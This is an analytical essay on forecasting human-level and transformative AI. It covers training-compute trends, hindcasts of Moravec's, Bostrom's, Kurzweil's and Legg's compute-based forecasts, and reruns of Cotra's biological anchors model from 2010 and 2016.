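The first well-known series on training compute, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (better known as "AI and Compute"), appeared in May 2018. It covers 15 systems from 2012 onwards and reports that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), published the same month, repeats OpenAI's figures and says that nobody at AI Impacts had verified them. AI Impacts specialised in such trends but apparently had no series of its own. In November 2019 OpenAI added ten older systems, going back to 1959, and found a doubling time of about two years before 2012. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covers 123 systems from 1952 to 2022.

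Few old papers state their training compute, so the compilers have to infer it. If a paper describes the network in enough detail, they count operations:

training compute = additions-and-multiplications per example × 2 × 3 × number of examples × passes through the data

AlexNet needed 0.75 billion multiply-adds to make a guess about one image, and its training went through 1.2 million images 90 times. Each multiply-add counts as 2 operations, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the network takes about twice as much computation as the guess, so training takes about 3 times as much as guessing alone. Multiplying these figures gives about 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

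If a paper gives only the hardware and the training time, the compilers multiply the number of chips by their top speed and the training time, and assume the chips did useful work about a third of the time. AlexNet ran on two graphics chips, each with a top speed of 1.58 trillion operations a second, for five to six days, which gives about 5.0 × 10¹⁷ operations. OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three for systems after 2012, and only within an order of magnitude for older ones. Errors of this size are tolerable because the series spans twenty orders of magnitude.

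The choice of systems is a bigger problem. Sevilla and colleagues required each system to learn from data, report experiments and advance the state of the art. It also had to be notable, for example by having more than 1,000 citations or being historically important. Citations accumulate for decades, so the notability test favours old neural network papers that deep learning later made famous. The learning requirement also excludes chess programs that only search through moves, though they were among the most celebrated AI systems of the 1990s.

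OpenAI chose well-known systems that had used a lot of compute for their time. It separately listed some influential work that had used little, including the variational autoencoder, a 2013 method for generating data, which took about a thousandth of AlexNet's compute. The choice of systems can change the trend considerably. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* gives growth rates for systems released between 2010 and June 2020, before GPT-3 enters the data. Compute grew 3.2-fold a year across all notable systems, and 6.9-fold a year across systems that ranked among the ten largest on release. Over a decade, the faster rate produces about 2,000 times as much growth as the slower one.

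### Extending the old trend for ten years

Sevilla and colleagues summarise their result as a doubling time of roughly 20 months before 2010 and roughly 6 months afterwards. Suppose that a forecaster at the end of 2010 had somehow had their data and extended the old trend to 2020. Growth over ten years, or 120 months, is

growth = 2^(120 / doubling time in months)

The old trend gives a factor of 2⁶, or 64, while the later one gives 2²⁰, or about a million. A forecaster using the old trend would have been too low by a factor of 2¹⁴, or about 16,000 (4.2 orders of magnitude).

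The paper's more exact doubling times, 21.3 and 5.7 months, widen the gap to 4.6 orders of magnitude. Uncertainty about the old trend makes little difference, because even the shortest doubling time in its 95% interval of 17 to 29 months gives only about 130-fold growth in a decade. Epoch AI's estimates, which use data up to May 2024, are similar. From 2010, training compute grew 4.1-fold a year for notable systems, equivalent to doubling every 5.9 months, and 5.3-fold a year for the ten largest. Compared with the 20-month trend, these rates give gaps of 4.3 and 5.4 orders of magnitude.

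A forecast of the single largest training run would have missed by more. Sevilla and colleagues also fitted a trend to the training compute of record-setting systems, which reached about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP in 2009 and had been doubling every 19.9 months. Extended to 2020, that trend gives about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. GPT-3 took 3 × 10²³, ten million times more. Faster growth explains only part of the gap. The records also jumped around the end of 2015, when systems such as AlphaGo began using 100 to 1,000 times more compute than the trend for other systems implied. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* puts total growth in training compute between 2010 and 2022 at a factor of 10 billion.

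### Spending on training

In both 2010 and 2016, there was no published series on what developers spent to train a system, but the other trends imply one. Before 2010, training compute doubled every 20 months, or grew tenfold every five and a half years. The price of computing had fallen tenfold every five to eight years since the 1940s, depending on the measure. The cost of training a notable system had therefore stayed roughly constant for half a century, and a forecaster in 2010 would naturally have expected that to continue.

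That stopped being true after 2010. Training compute grew 4.1-fold a year, and a tenfold price fall every four years accounts for a factor of 1.8. Developers supplied the remaining factor of 2.3 by buying more chips, running them for longer or using them better. If prices fell tenfold only every twelve years, developers supplied a factor of 3.4. OpenAI likewise attributed the growth mainly to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. A 2010 forecast of training compute would thus have overestimated how fast prices would fall and underestimated how fast spending would grow. These errors work in opposite directions, but the spending error was much larger.

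By the end of 2016, the change was visible in published papers. AlexNet had used two graphics chips in 2012. In late 2016, researchers at Google reported an automated search for better network designs that, by OpenAI's calculation, used 800 chips for 28 days. Costs were harder to establish. Even in 2018, OpenAI could say only that the hardware for the largest runs probably cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy. Sevilla and colleagues cite a later estimate of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor to AlphaGo.

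### Whether the break was visible in 2016

In 2010 there were only early signs that training compute would start growing faster. Researchers had pointed out by 2005 that graphics chips could train large models, and in 2009 one group used them to train a network with 100 million parameters. The shift to faster growth was also gradual. Sevilla and colleagues see no jump around 2010, and their results barely change if they start the new era in 2012. They chose 2010 mainly for historical reasons, since by then training on graphics chips was common and deep networks were already competitive on some tasks.

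In 2016 the break was measurable. The 20 systems in the dataset from 2010 to 2016 give a doubling time of 5.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.9 to 8.5 months. The interval for the years before 2010 is far higher, starting at 17 months. Someone could have drawn the chart in 2016 by reading roughly forty papers and doing the arithmetic. They would have had to choose the systems without knowing which would become famous, but that probably would not have hidden a difference as large as 5 months versus 20.

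Finding the break in the trend would have improved a 2016 forecast for 2020. Over four years, the new 5.3-month doubling time gives about 530-fold growth, while the old 20-month doubling time gives about fivefold. The doubling time in the dataset for systems from 2016 to 2022 was 6.7 months, or about 140-fold growth in four years. The new trend would therefore have overestimated growth by a factor of four, compared with an underestimate by a factor of 27 from the old trend.

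After OpenAI announced that the compute used in the largest AI training runs was doubling every 3.4 months, that growth almost stopped for a while. In *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, Alex Lyzhov (2021) counted less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten in the previous three years. Staying on OpenAI's trend would have required a training run with about 100 times the compute of GPT-3. Epoch AI later concluded that, excluding two versions of AlphaGo that distort the trend, growth among the ten largest systems had slowed to about 4.2-fold a year after 2018.

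The table shows what trend data a forecaster could have had in 2010 and in 2016. "Knowable with effort" means the source material was public, but nobody seems to have compiled it.

| Input | End of | Published | Knowable with effort | Unknowable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of computing | 2010 | Long series to 2006, recently a tenfold fall about every 4 years | How much the rate had varied by type of computer | How slowly prices would fall in the 2010s |
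| | 2016 | Comparison of several series, some reaching 2014 | The slowdown, from graphics chips and benchmark scores | How long the slowdown would last |
| Brain's computation | 2010 | About a dozen estimates, mostly 10¹² to 10¹⁸ operations a second | Which assumptions cause the spread | Which estimate, if any, is the right guide for AI |
| | 2016 | Much the same | Much the same | Much the same |
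| Algorithmic progress | 2010 | Speed-ups on selected problems | Long-run gains in chess and other fields | Efficiency gains in deep learning |
| | 2016 | Gains in six fields, with only accuracy scores for machine learning | How cheaply newer networks could match AlexNet | Gains after 2016 |
| Training compute | 2010 | No series | Doubling about every 20 months | The faster growth that followed |
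| | 2016 | No series | Doubling about every 5 months since 2010 | The slowdown among the largest systems after 2018 |
| Spending on training | 2010 | No series | Roughly constant cost per system | That developers would soon pay millions |
| | 2016 | No series | The rise from a few chips to hundreds | How far budgets would go |

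## Moravec's 1988 forecast and its successors

As early as the 1970s, forecasters used the price of computing to predict when human-level AI would arrive, so a modeller can check some real forecasts instead of running a hindcast. The best known is in Moravec's *Mind Children*. Hindsight can still affect which old forecasts people remember and how they read them, and readers disagree even about which year Moravec predicted.

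### From the retina to the brain

Moravec had made forecasts before *Mind Children*. He writes in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that in 1974 he estimated that a brain performs about 10¹² operations a second, while AI researchers' computers managed about a million. Transistor prices were falling a hundredfold every decade, so he thought that an effort like the Apollo programme could link a million of Intel's new single-chip computers within about ten years, for a few billion dollars. He also argued in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, an essay from the same decade, that the millionfold gap could close in ten years. No such project followed, and by the end of the 1970s he expected a powerful enough supercomputer in about twenty years, if people worked on it as hard as the weapons laboratories worked on theirs.

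For the book he started from the retina, because biologists understood it well and robot-vision programs already did a similar job. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gives the arithmetic. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points in an image, ten times a second, and a program needs about 100 instructions for each detection:

10⁶ detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 10⁹ instructions a second

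In 1988 Moravec assumed that a brain had the computing power of ten thousand retinas, which gives 10¹³ calculations per second. In *The Universal Robot*, he describes this as the power of ten thousand Cray 2s, a leading supercomputer of the time. He later said that he had scaled up by the number of neurons, but the counts in his 1998 article (100 million in the retina, 100 billion in the brain) give a factor of only 1,000. In the 1990s he switched to scaling by volume, because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones. This gives a factor of 100,000 and raised his estimate to 10¹⁴. The choice of scaling rule alone can therefore move the estimate from 10¹² to 10¹⁴.

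Finally, *Mind Children* projected that if the fall in computing costs continued, a machine with 10¹³ operations a second would cost $10 million before 2010 and $1,000 by 2030. These figures imply that prices fall tenfold every five years, the same rate as in Moravec's 1974 chart of transistor prices. Each tenfold increase in the budget therefore brings the date forward by five years, and each tenfold increase in the estimate for the brain puts it back by five. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the imaginary Moravec says that an error of three orders of magnitude would delay the date by only ten years, but at the real Moravec's rate the delay would be fifteen.

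Yudkowsky treats 2010 as the year Moravec expected human-level AI. But Moravec's 1988 book also has a passage headed "Human equivalence in 40 years", which points to 2028, and he later remembered predicting a $10,000 machine by about 2020 or 2030. The 2010 date is perhaps best read as the earliest date on which someone with $10 million could try to build it.

### The hardware came early and the AI did not

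In a footnote to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky writes that Moravec "just about nailed" the supercomputer forecast, since the actual year was 2008. The forecast probably came true several years earlier. Bostrom notes in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) that the US Department of Energy had ordered a machine of the forecast speed for 2000, at a cost of $85 million. In 2004 Virginia Tech built one from 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million, so that speed was available for less than Moravec's $10 million at least five years before his deadline.

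What failed was the step from hardware to AI. Yudkowsky's objection can be written as a condition for the year t in which AI arrives:

H(t) ≥ R(K(t))

Moravec had good data on available hardware. The hardware needed to build a mind depends on what people know about building one, but he treated it as a constant, the brain's own 10¹³ operations per second, as if people would have the knowledge once they had the hardware. Yudkowsky argues that the hardware requirement must fall as knowledge grows, that nobody can plot how either will change over time, and that a brain shows only how much hardware evolution needed. He adds that if enough hardware were nearly sufficient, supercomputers should already have been better at matching a spider's agility and eyesight.

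Moravec had a reason to expect knowledge to follow hardware. According to his 1998 article, the computers that ran AI programs stayed at about a million instructions a second from 1960 to 1990, because budgets shrank as fast as machines got cheaper. After 1990 their power doubled every year, and programs began to read text and recognise speech. His adviser, John McCarthy, thought instead that existing computers were powerful enough and only breakthroughs were missing. Muehlhauser quotes McCarthy in 1977 asking for "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project" and expecting to wait five to 500 years.

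Deep learning gives Moravec some support, since neural networks were an old idea that worked much better on faster chips. He came close to anticipating it in his 1998 article, where he expected learning to matter more as computers grew. Programmers could tune a small program by hand, he wrote, but larger programs had too many settings, and learning programs adjusted those better. He foresaw language models much less well. He pictured computers as a rising flood that had covered arithmetic, was reaching chess and theorem proving, and would cover movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction last. He expected machines that could talk intelligently on any subject only at that last stage, but language models could converse on most subjects while robots still struggled with housework.

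The 1988 calculation also leaves out the computation needed for training. By 1998 Moravec had distinguished training a mind from running it. He suggested that factories would train robots' programs on supercomputers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own computer, then copy the results into every robot. He did not derive a date from this. Using his figure of 10¹⁴ operations a second for the robot, the supercomputer would do 10¹⁷ a second, or about 3 × 10²⁴ in a year, roughly ten times what GPT-3's training took. That total is surprisingly close to modern training runs, but it relies on hindsight, because only someone who knows how AI developed would pick that remark from the article and multiply it by a year.

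Correcting the budget in Moravec's 1988 forecast makes it less accurate. If the model uses $1 billion, which large AI developers can now afford, instead of $10 million, the predicted date moves ten years earlier, from about 2010 to about 2000. The error was mainly in the model's structure, which had no term for training or knowledge.

### Four later forecasts

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reports that in 1999 Moravec moved his date for human-level AI from 2010 to 2040. His date for when the hardware would be available had hardly changed. In his 1998 article, he expected home computers to reach 10¹⁴ operations a second before 2030, and he thought prices were falling faster than before, which offset his higher estimate of the brain's computing power. But he no longer expected anyone to use a supercomputer for AI. He asked why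 someone would tie up a $20 million machine to make one artificial human when millions of real ones were available, and thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000. This was reasonable after thirty years of shrinking budgets, but it made his spending assumption less accurate, because developers went on to spend far more than $10 million.

He also checked the new figure against chess. When Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, it examined 200 million positions a second. That was equivalent to about 3 trillion instructions a second on an ordinary computer, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for a brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, and counted this as support for his figure. But he had no separate evidence for that fraction, and might have found one third plausible too if Deep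 Blue had needed ten times the power.

Bostrom's 1998 paper uses Moravec's 10¹⁴ as its lower estimate. The upper one counts every signal in the brain:

10¹¹ neurons × 5,000 synapses × 100 signals a second × 5 bits = 2.5 × 10¹⁷

Bostrom rounded this to 10¹⁷. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 did 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. If speeds doubled every 12 to 18 months, supercomputers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024, and AI researchers might wait up to a decade longer for access. Unlike Moravec in 1988, Bostrom separately estimated when the missing knowledge would arrive. He thought neuroscientists might understand the brain's basic principles well enough by about 2012, which he called "a wild guess". The paper makes a case for expecting superhuman AI by about 2033.

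The hardware half of this forecast did well. IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed 10¹⁴ operations per second by October 2005. On the knowledge half, Bostrom wrote that backpropagation, which calculates how to adjust each setting in a neural network, suited networks of up to a few thousand neurons but did not scale well. He looked to neuroscience for learning rules that might do better. Developers have since trained every major language model with backpropagation. In a 2008 postscript, Bostrom put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%.

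In 2001 Kurzweil expected that by 2023 a $1,000 computer would match the human brain, which he put at 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. Computing prices fell more slowly after 2010, which almost certainly left $1,000 computers short of that speed in 2023. Kurzweil also extended the price trend for decades past human-level AI, to a one-cent computer in 2059 with ten billion times a brain's power. Yudkowsky recalls asking him at a talk in about 2004 whether machines that think thousands of times faster than people would break the trend. By Yudkowsky's account, Kurzweil replied that the machines' research was what would keep it going.

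Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, gave 2028 as his expected date for human-level AI in a 2009 blog post and stood by it in 2012, according to AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*. AI Futures Project says Legg was among those who extrapolated from the brain's operations per second, and dates his forecast to about 2000. AI Impacts describes the 2009 post as based on progress in neuroscience and AI, so its forecast may depend less on a compute figure than the other forecasts do.

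| Forecast | Operations a second | Machine | Hardware date | Human-level AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked chips | About 1984, with an Apollo-scale effort | No separate date |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | $10 million, or $1,000 | Before 2010, or by 2030 | 2010 or 2028, depending on the reading |
| Moravec, 1998–99 | 10¹⁴ | About $1,000 | 2020s | 2040 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ | Fastest supercomputer | 2004–2008, or 2015–2024 | A case for superhuman AI by about 2033 |
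| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | $1,000 | 2023 | Late 2020s |
| Legg, 2009 | None given | None given | None given | 2028 |

The forecast dates agree more closely than the inputs behind them. Kurzweil assumed that $1,000 would have to buy 200 times as much computation as Moravec did in 1998, but he still predicted the 2020s, so he must have assumed that prices would fall faster. This agreement is weak evidence that the method works, because it would also appear if forecasters had a rough date in mind and chose inputs that gave it.

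### Platt's law

That suspicion is the serious point behind Platt's law, the half-joking rule that forecasters always put AI thirty years away. Yudkowsky's other example is a 1993 speech in which the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence "within thirty years". Yudkowsky guesses that Vinge chose the number as a nod to Platt, whom the speech cites. Later in the speech, Vinge said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Cotra's 2020 median of about 2050 also fits the rule.

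Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, replied that the rule fits past forecasts poorly. Alexander's *Biological Anchors* describes a chart on which Matthew Barnett drew Platt's line through forecasts that AI Impacts had collected. The line appears to fit well, but Karnofsky objects that people judging by eye overlook the outliers, and he doubts that a fitted trend would lie close to it. The forecasts in the table partly support him. Moravec's lead time grew from about ten years in 1974 to 41 in 1999. Legg's shrank from 19 years to 16 between 2009 and 2012 because he kept the same date, as a forecaster with a real estimate should.

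A proper test would need better data. Muehlhauser examined a collection of 65 forecasts, about 70% of which came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Only three of the forecasts dated from 1971 to 1992. Two were Moravec's, and all three extrapolated computing power.

Karnofsky also argued that Moravec had done well. He took the 1988 forecast to be 2010 to 2020 and compared it with the usual opinion that such AI was far off. Karnofsky's own median for transformative AI was then around 2060, which would make Moravec forty or fifty years early, but he still found the forecast impressive because it is so hard to forecast a technology decades ahead with no plan for building it.

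His case looks stronger now. AI Futures Project wrote in December 2025 that combined prediction markets implied a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2030, and called the record of Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg "surprisingly good" compared with what their contemporaries would probably have said. By November 2026 its forecasters thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. If human-level AI arrives in about 2030, Legg's forecast will have been about two years off, Moravec's original forecast of 2010 about twenty years too early, and his revised forecast of 2040 about ten years too late.

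How good Moravec's forecast looks depends on the comparison. He wrote in 1998 that many experienced AI researchers expected human-level AI to take a few centuries, and his forecast is clearly better than theirs. It compares less well with a 1972 survey, cited by Muehlhauser, of 67 British and American computer scientists. In that survey, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. The median answer therefore fell between 1992 and 2022, and it did not rely on a calculation about the retina, as Moravec's forecast did.

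Platt's law is an even harder benchmark to beat. Applied in 1988, it gives 2018. If AI arrives in 2030, that is an error of 12 years, against 20 for Moravec's 2010. The skill score used earlier for economic forecasts is then 1 − 20/12, or about −0.7. If Moravec's forecast is taken as 2028 instead, the score is 1 − 2/12, or about 0.8. His score therefore depends on which sentence of *Mind Children* the scorer treats as the forecast.

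*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a post that sides with Yudkowsky against Cotra's model, argues that forecasts should be judged by whether they were correct. By that standard, the late-2020s forecasts may soon count as successes for the approach Yudkowsky rejects. But Kurzweil based his date on a $1,000 computer, and the developers now closest to human-level AI train their systems on machines that cost vastly more. If he is right about the year, it will be partly because he underestimated the computation needed and greatly underestimated the budget, errors that shift the predicted date in opposite directions.

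## The biological anchors model rerun from 2010 and 2016

Cotra's 2020 biological anchors model centres on the cost of training, which Moravec's 1988 calculation left out. In a 2021 podcast interview, she defined transformative AI as software that makes economic growth ten times faster, so an economy that had doubled every 25 years would double every two and a half.

### Six estimates of the requirement

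Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimates that a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. She allows an AI ten times as much because she judged the network designs of 2020 to be somewhat cruder than brains. Four of her six estimates, or anchors, then use the formula

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the AI performs in one second of human-speed thought, about 10¹⁶. P is its number of parameters, usually about 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly fewer than the synapses in a brain. K × P^α is the number of training examples it needs, with α about 0.8. H is the horizon length, which is how much experience the AI needs before its performance can be judged. This takes about a second or less for a program that predicts the next word, but might take years for one that learns to run a company. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty, so she split its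 possible values into short, medium and long ranges.

For the medium horizon, H is about nine hours, or 32,000 seconds, and the number of examples is roughly 10¹⁴. Multiplying gives 10¹⁶ × 32,000 × 10¹⁴, or about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

| Anchor | Basis | FLOP required in 2020 | Weight | Requirement halves every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a brain computes by age 32, times about 1,000 | 10²⁸ | 5% | 3.5 years |
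| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% | 3 years |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 3 years |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2 years |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% | 2 years |
| Evolution | Everything nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2 years |

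Cotra assigns the remaining 10% to the possibility that none of the anchors is large enough, in which case she assumes transformative AI does not arrive this century.

The lifetime anchor includes a factor of 1,000 because AI systems need far more experience than people do. GPT-3 was trained on about as much text as a person could read in 100 lifetimes, and AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, was trained on 10,000 lifetimes of play. The evolution anchor multiplies 10¹⁶ seconds by 10²⁵ FLOP a second, the total for all the animals alive at once, most of which are about as complex as a nematode worm.

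Cotra also lowered the probability that transformative AI would need little training compute. Training AlphaStar took about 10²³ FLOP and cost around $1 million, and she argued that if that much compute were enough, some company would already have built a transformative AI. She ruled out requirements below 10²³ FLOP and discounted those up to 10²⁷, which removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's.

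### Solving for the year

Three trends determine when a requirement becomes affordable. Cotra's best guess was that spending on the largest training run would be $1 billion in 2025 and would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP. She assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025 and that this amount would double every 2.5 years. Algorithmic progress lowers the requirement itself at the rates in the table, up to a maximum reduction of between 100-fold and 100,000-fold, depending on the anchor.

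Cotra deliberately set algorithmic progress below the measured rates. Passages that Alexander quotes in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* show that, in her main source, the compute needed for image recognition halved every 16 months. She thought progress towards transformative AI would be slower because researchers cannot directly optimise a task that no system can yet do.

The milestone becomes affordable in the first year t when

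S(t) × D(t) ≥ R / A(t)

S is spending in dollars, D is FLOP per dollar, R is the requirement with the algorithms of the starting year, and A is the gain from better algorithms since then. If all three trends are exponential, taking logarithms to base ten turns this into straight lines, and the year is

t = t₀ + (log R − log S₀ − log D₀) / (g_S + g_D + g_A)

The numerator is the number of orders of magnitude between what is affordable in the starting year t₀ and what is required. Each g is a growth rate in orders of magnitude per year, so a quantity that doubles every n years has g = 0.301/n.

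Alexander reports that keeping only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the estimates, so that anchor can stand in for the whole model. With Cotra's inputs, developers in 2025 can spend $10⁹ at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, which buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. By then algorithmic progress has lowered the requirement to about 5 × 10³³ FLOP, leaving a gap of 7.1 orders of magnitude. Each year, higher spending closes 0.15 orders of magnitude of the gap, cheaper compute 0.12 and better algorithms 0.15, so the gap closes in 17 years, in 2042. Cotra's full model has a later median, about 2050, mainly because it includes the long-horizon and evolution anchors and because spending and algorithmic gains eventually reach their limits.

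Cotra gave each anchor a wide probability distribution but each trend a single value. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* objects that the final date therefore doesn't reflect uncertainty about the trends. Forecasts of these trends differed considerably even when they were made at about the same time. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's figures with those of superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, in a 2022 tournament. Their median forecasts were that the most expensive training run would cost $35 million rather than $1 billion, a dollar would buy 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025, and compute prices would halve every 4.1 years. With these numbers, the formula gives 2047 instead of 2042.

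### Did Cotra run it from earlier years?

The imaginary Open Philanthropy in Yudkowsky's dialogue claims that the method would also have pointed to around 2050 in earlier years, so we can't assume that Cotra obtained this result. Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* quotes long passages of Cotra's report but does not defend the model by citing a successful run from the past. Karnofsky writes that he and Cotra would not have made a similar estimate in 1990, because there was not enough information for one to make much sense.

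Some parts of the model are also specific to 2020. Cotra stresses that her requirements apply to that year's architectures and algorithms. The discount for small requirements is based on AlphaStar. In 2010 such a discount would have had no effect, because the largest training runs then took less than 10¹⁵ FLOP, far below any plausible requirement under the anchors.

The runs below are therefore illustrations with stated inputs, and they use the medium-horizon anchor unless they specify another.

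### 2010 inputs in the 2020 model

A forecaster in 2010 would have needed to estimate the price of computing. Virginia Tech's 2004 supercomputer did about 10¹³ operations a second and cost about $6 million, which works out to 1.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per dollar over three years of use. If prices fell tenfold every four years, as the data available in 2010 suggested, a dollar in 2010 bought about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations.

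The run sets spending at the $10 million that Moravec had in mind in 1988 and holds it constant, because the cost of training a notable system had barely changed for decades. Nobody had measured algorithmic progress in a usable way, so the run uses Cotra's assumption that the compute requirement halves every two years. At that rate, the requirement ten years earlier is 32 times larger, or about 10³⁶ FLOP.

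The affordable amount in 2010 is then 5 × 10²² FLOP, which leaves a gap of 13.3 orders of magnitude. Falling compute prices close 0.25 orders of magnitude a year and better algorithms close another 0.15, so the gap closes in 33 years, in 2043.

That is only a year later than the 2020 inputs gave. Rerun from 2010, the other anchors give dates between 2028 (lifetime) and 2059 (evolution), each within three years of the date from the 2020 inputs. The imaginary Open Philanthropy's claim therefore looks at least roughly right.

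But the agreement depends on assuming a $10 million budget for a hypothetical large project. Each tenfold change in the budget moves the date by two and a half years, and nothing in the 2010 data favors a particular budget. The record-setting training runs of the time used less than a dollar's worth of computing at the price above, and extrapolating from that actual spending would have given 2063. Starting from $10 million and also assuming Cotra's two-year doubling would have given 2034. The budget is the kind of informal parameter Yudkowsky complained about, since a modeller who knows the answer is supposed to be near 2050 can find a defensible budget that gives it.

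The other inputs also affect the date, though most affect it less. P is proportional to F in the formula, so the requirement grows as F^1.8. Replacing Cotra's brain estimate with Moravec's 10¹⁴ moves the date to 2039, and using Bostrom's 10¹⁷ moves it to 2052. Leaving out algorithmic progress moves it to 2063.

The run also implies that $10 million would buy 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2020, about 16 times the 10²⁴ that Cotra's prices imply. Computing got cheaper much more slowly than the run assumed, but developers became willing to spend far more than it assumed. Over several decades these two errors roughly cancel, so they have little effect on the final date.

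### The same inputs without a training cost

Few people in 2010 would have used Cotra's structure. The usual approach, which Moravec, Kurzweil and Bostrom had taken, left out training cost and algorithmic progress.

With the same price data, $10 million in 2010 buys a machine that does about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. If human-level AI needs 10¹⁴ operations a second, the hardware was available in 2007. If it needs 10¹⁷, the hardware would arrive in 2019. With Cotra's own figure for running the AI, 10¹⁶, the hardware would arrive in 2015.

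Leaving out training is the clearest case in which the model's structure decides the result. It brings the date forward by 28 years, from 2043 to 2015, with the same price data, budget and AI size. No reasonable change to the 2010 inputs has as large an effect.

A forecaster in 2010 could also have erred in the opposite direction. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky recalls someone around 2006 who calculated that evolution had used about 10⁴³ operations to produce the human brain and concluded that AI was a long way off. On the 2010 price trend, with no algorithmic progress, $10 million would first buy that many operations in 2091. So forecasters who agreed on the price of computers could have predicted anything from 2007 to 2091, depending on which biological quantity they used to estimate the computation required.

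### 2016 inputs

If a forecaster at the end of 2016 extends the 2010 trends by six years, the date stays at 2043, because the calculation still uses the same trends. But the growth of training runs had changed. Anyone who compiled the figures could have seen that training compute had doubled about every 5.3 months since 2010.

At that rate, training compute grows from AlexNet's 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2012 to 2.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP in 2016. The requirement in 2016 is 1.2 × 10³⁵ FLOP, four times Cotra's 2020 figure, so the gap is 14.7 orders of magnitude. In this rerun, larger training runs close the gap by 0.68 orders of magnitude a year and better algorithms by 0.15. The gap therefore closes after 17.6 years, in 2034, nine years earlier than in the 2010 run.

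This rerun is fairly accurate on the outcome that can be checked soonest. It predicts a training run of about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020, roughly half the 3 × 10²³ FLOP used to train GPT-3.

Whether developers could keep this up until 2034 depends on prices. If the price of computing keeps falling tenfold every four years, the final training run costs about $65 billion, which is below Cotra's limit of 1% of GDP, or roughly $200 billion. But in 2016 a careful forecaster could have noticed that prices had been falling much more slowly since about 2011. If prices fall tenfold only every twelve years, spending reaches the limit in 2028. After that, further progress comes only from cheaper chips and better algorithms, and the forecast date moves to 2048.

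The slower price trend therefore adds 14 years, more than the discovery of faster-growing training runs takes away. It would add another 16 if the run included Cotra's limit on algorithmic gains for this anchor, which stops the requirement from falling below 3 × 10³¹ FLOP. In the 2010 and 2020 runs, the same limit adds only a year or two. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* argues that hardware prices will probably fall more slowly than Cotra assumed in the 2020 version, and that the date is more uncertain than her model suggests.

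None of the 2010 or 2016 runs would have predicted language models, because the model has a single milestone and gives no date for a program that writes essays or passes exams. The model also assumes from the start that deep learning succeeds, because its requirement is for training a very large neural network.

### Bees, people and pictures

Transformative AI has no arrival date to test the model against yet, but the formula can also be applied to smaller brains, as Cotra did to judge how plausible her estimates were. She calculated, for example, that AlphaStar's training took less computation than all the nervous systems alive in our distant ancestors' time performed in one second. If AI training were only as efficient as evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as a primitive jellyfish. It was clearly more capable, which is one reason she gave only about a 10% probability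 to requirements larger than the evolution anchor's. The genome anchor implies that somebody could have trained a mouse-sized network to pick up new skills quickly for about $2 million in 2020. No such network existed despite various attempts, which she counted as substantial evidence against that anchor. She wrote that the model as a whole implies AI systems in 2020 should be well below mice and "only somewhat more capable than bees".

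A bee's brain has about a billion synapses. An artificial bee needs F = 10¹⁰, using Cotra's rate for nematodes of roughly one operation per synapse per second and the same tenfold allowance for cruder designs. Scaling down the short-horizon anchor with a one-second horizon gives 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP with 2020 algorithms and about 5 × 10¹⁹ with 2010 algorithms. The 2010 amount would have cost about $10,000 that year. AlexNet, which used a hundredth of that amount, started the rapid improvement in image recognition in 2012, so the date is reasonable for insect-level vision.

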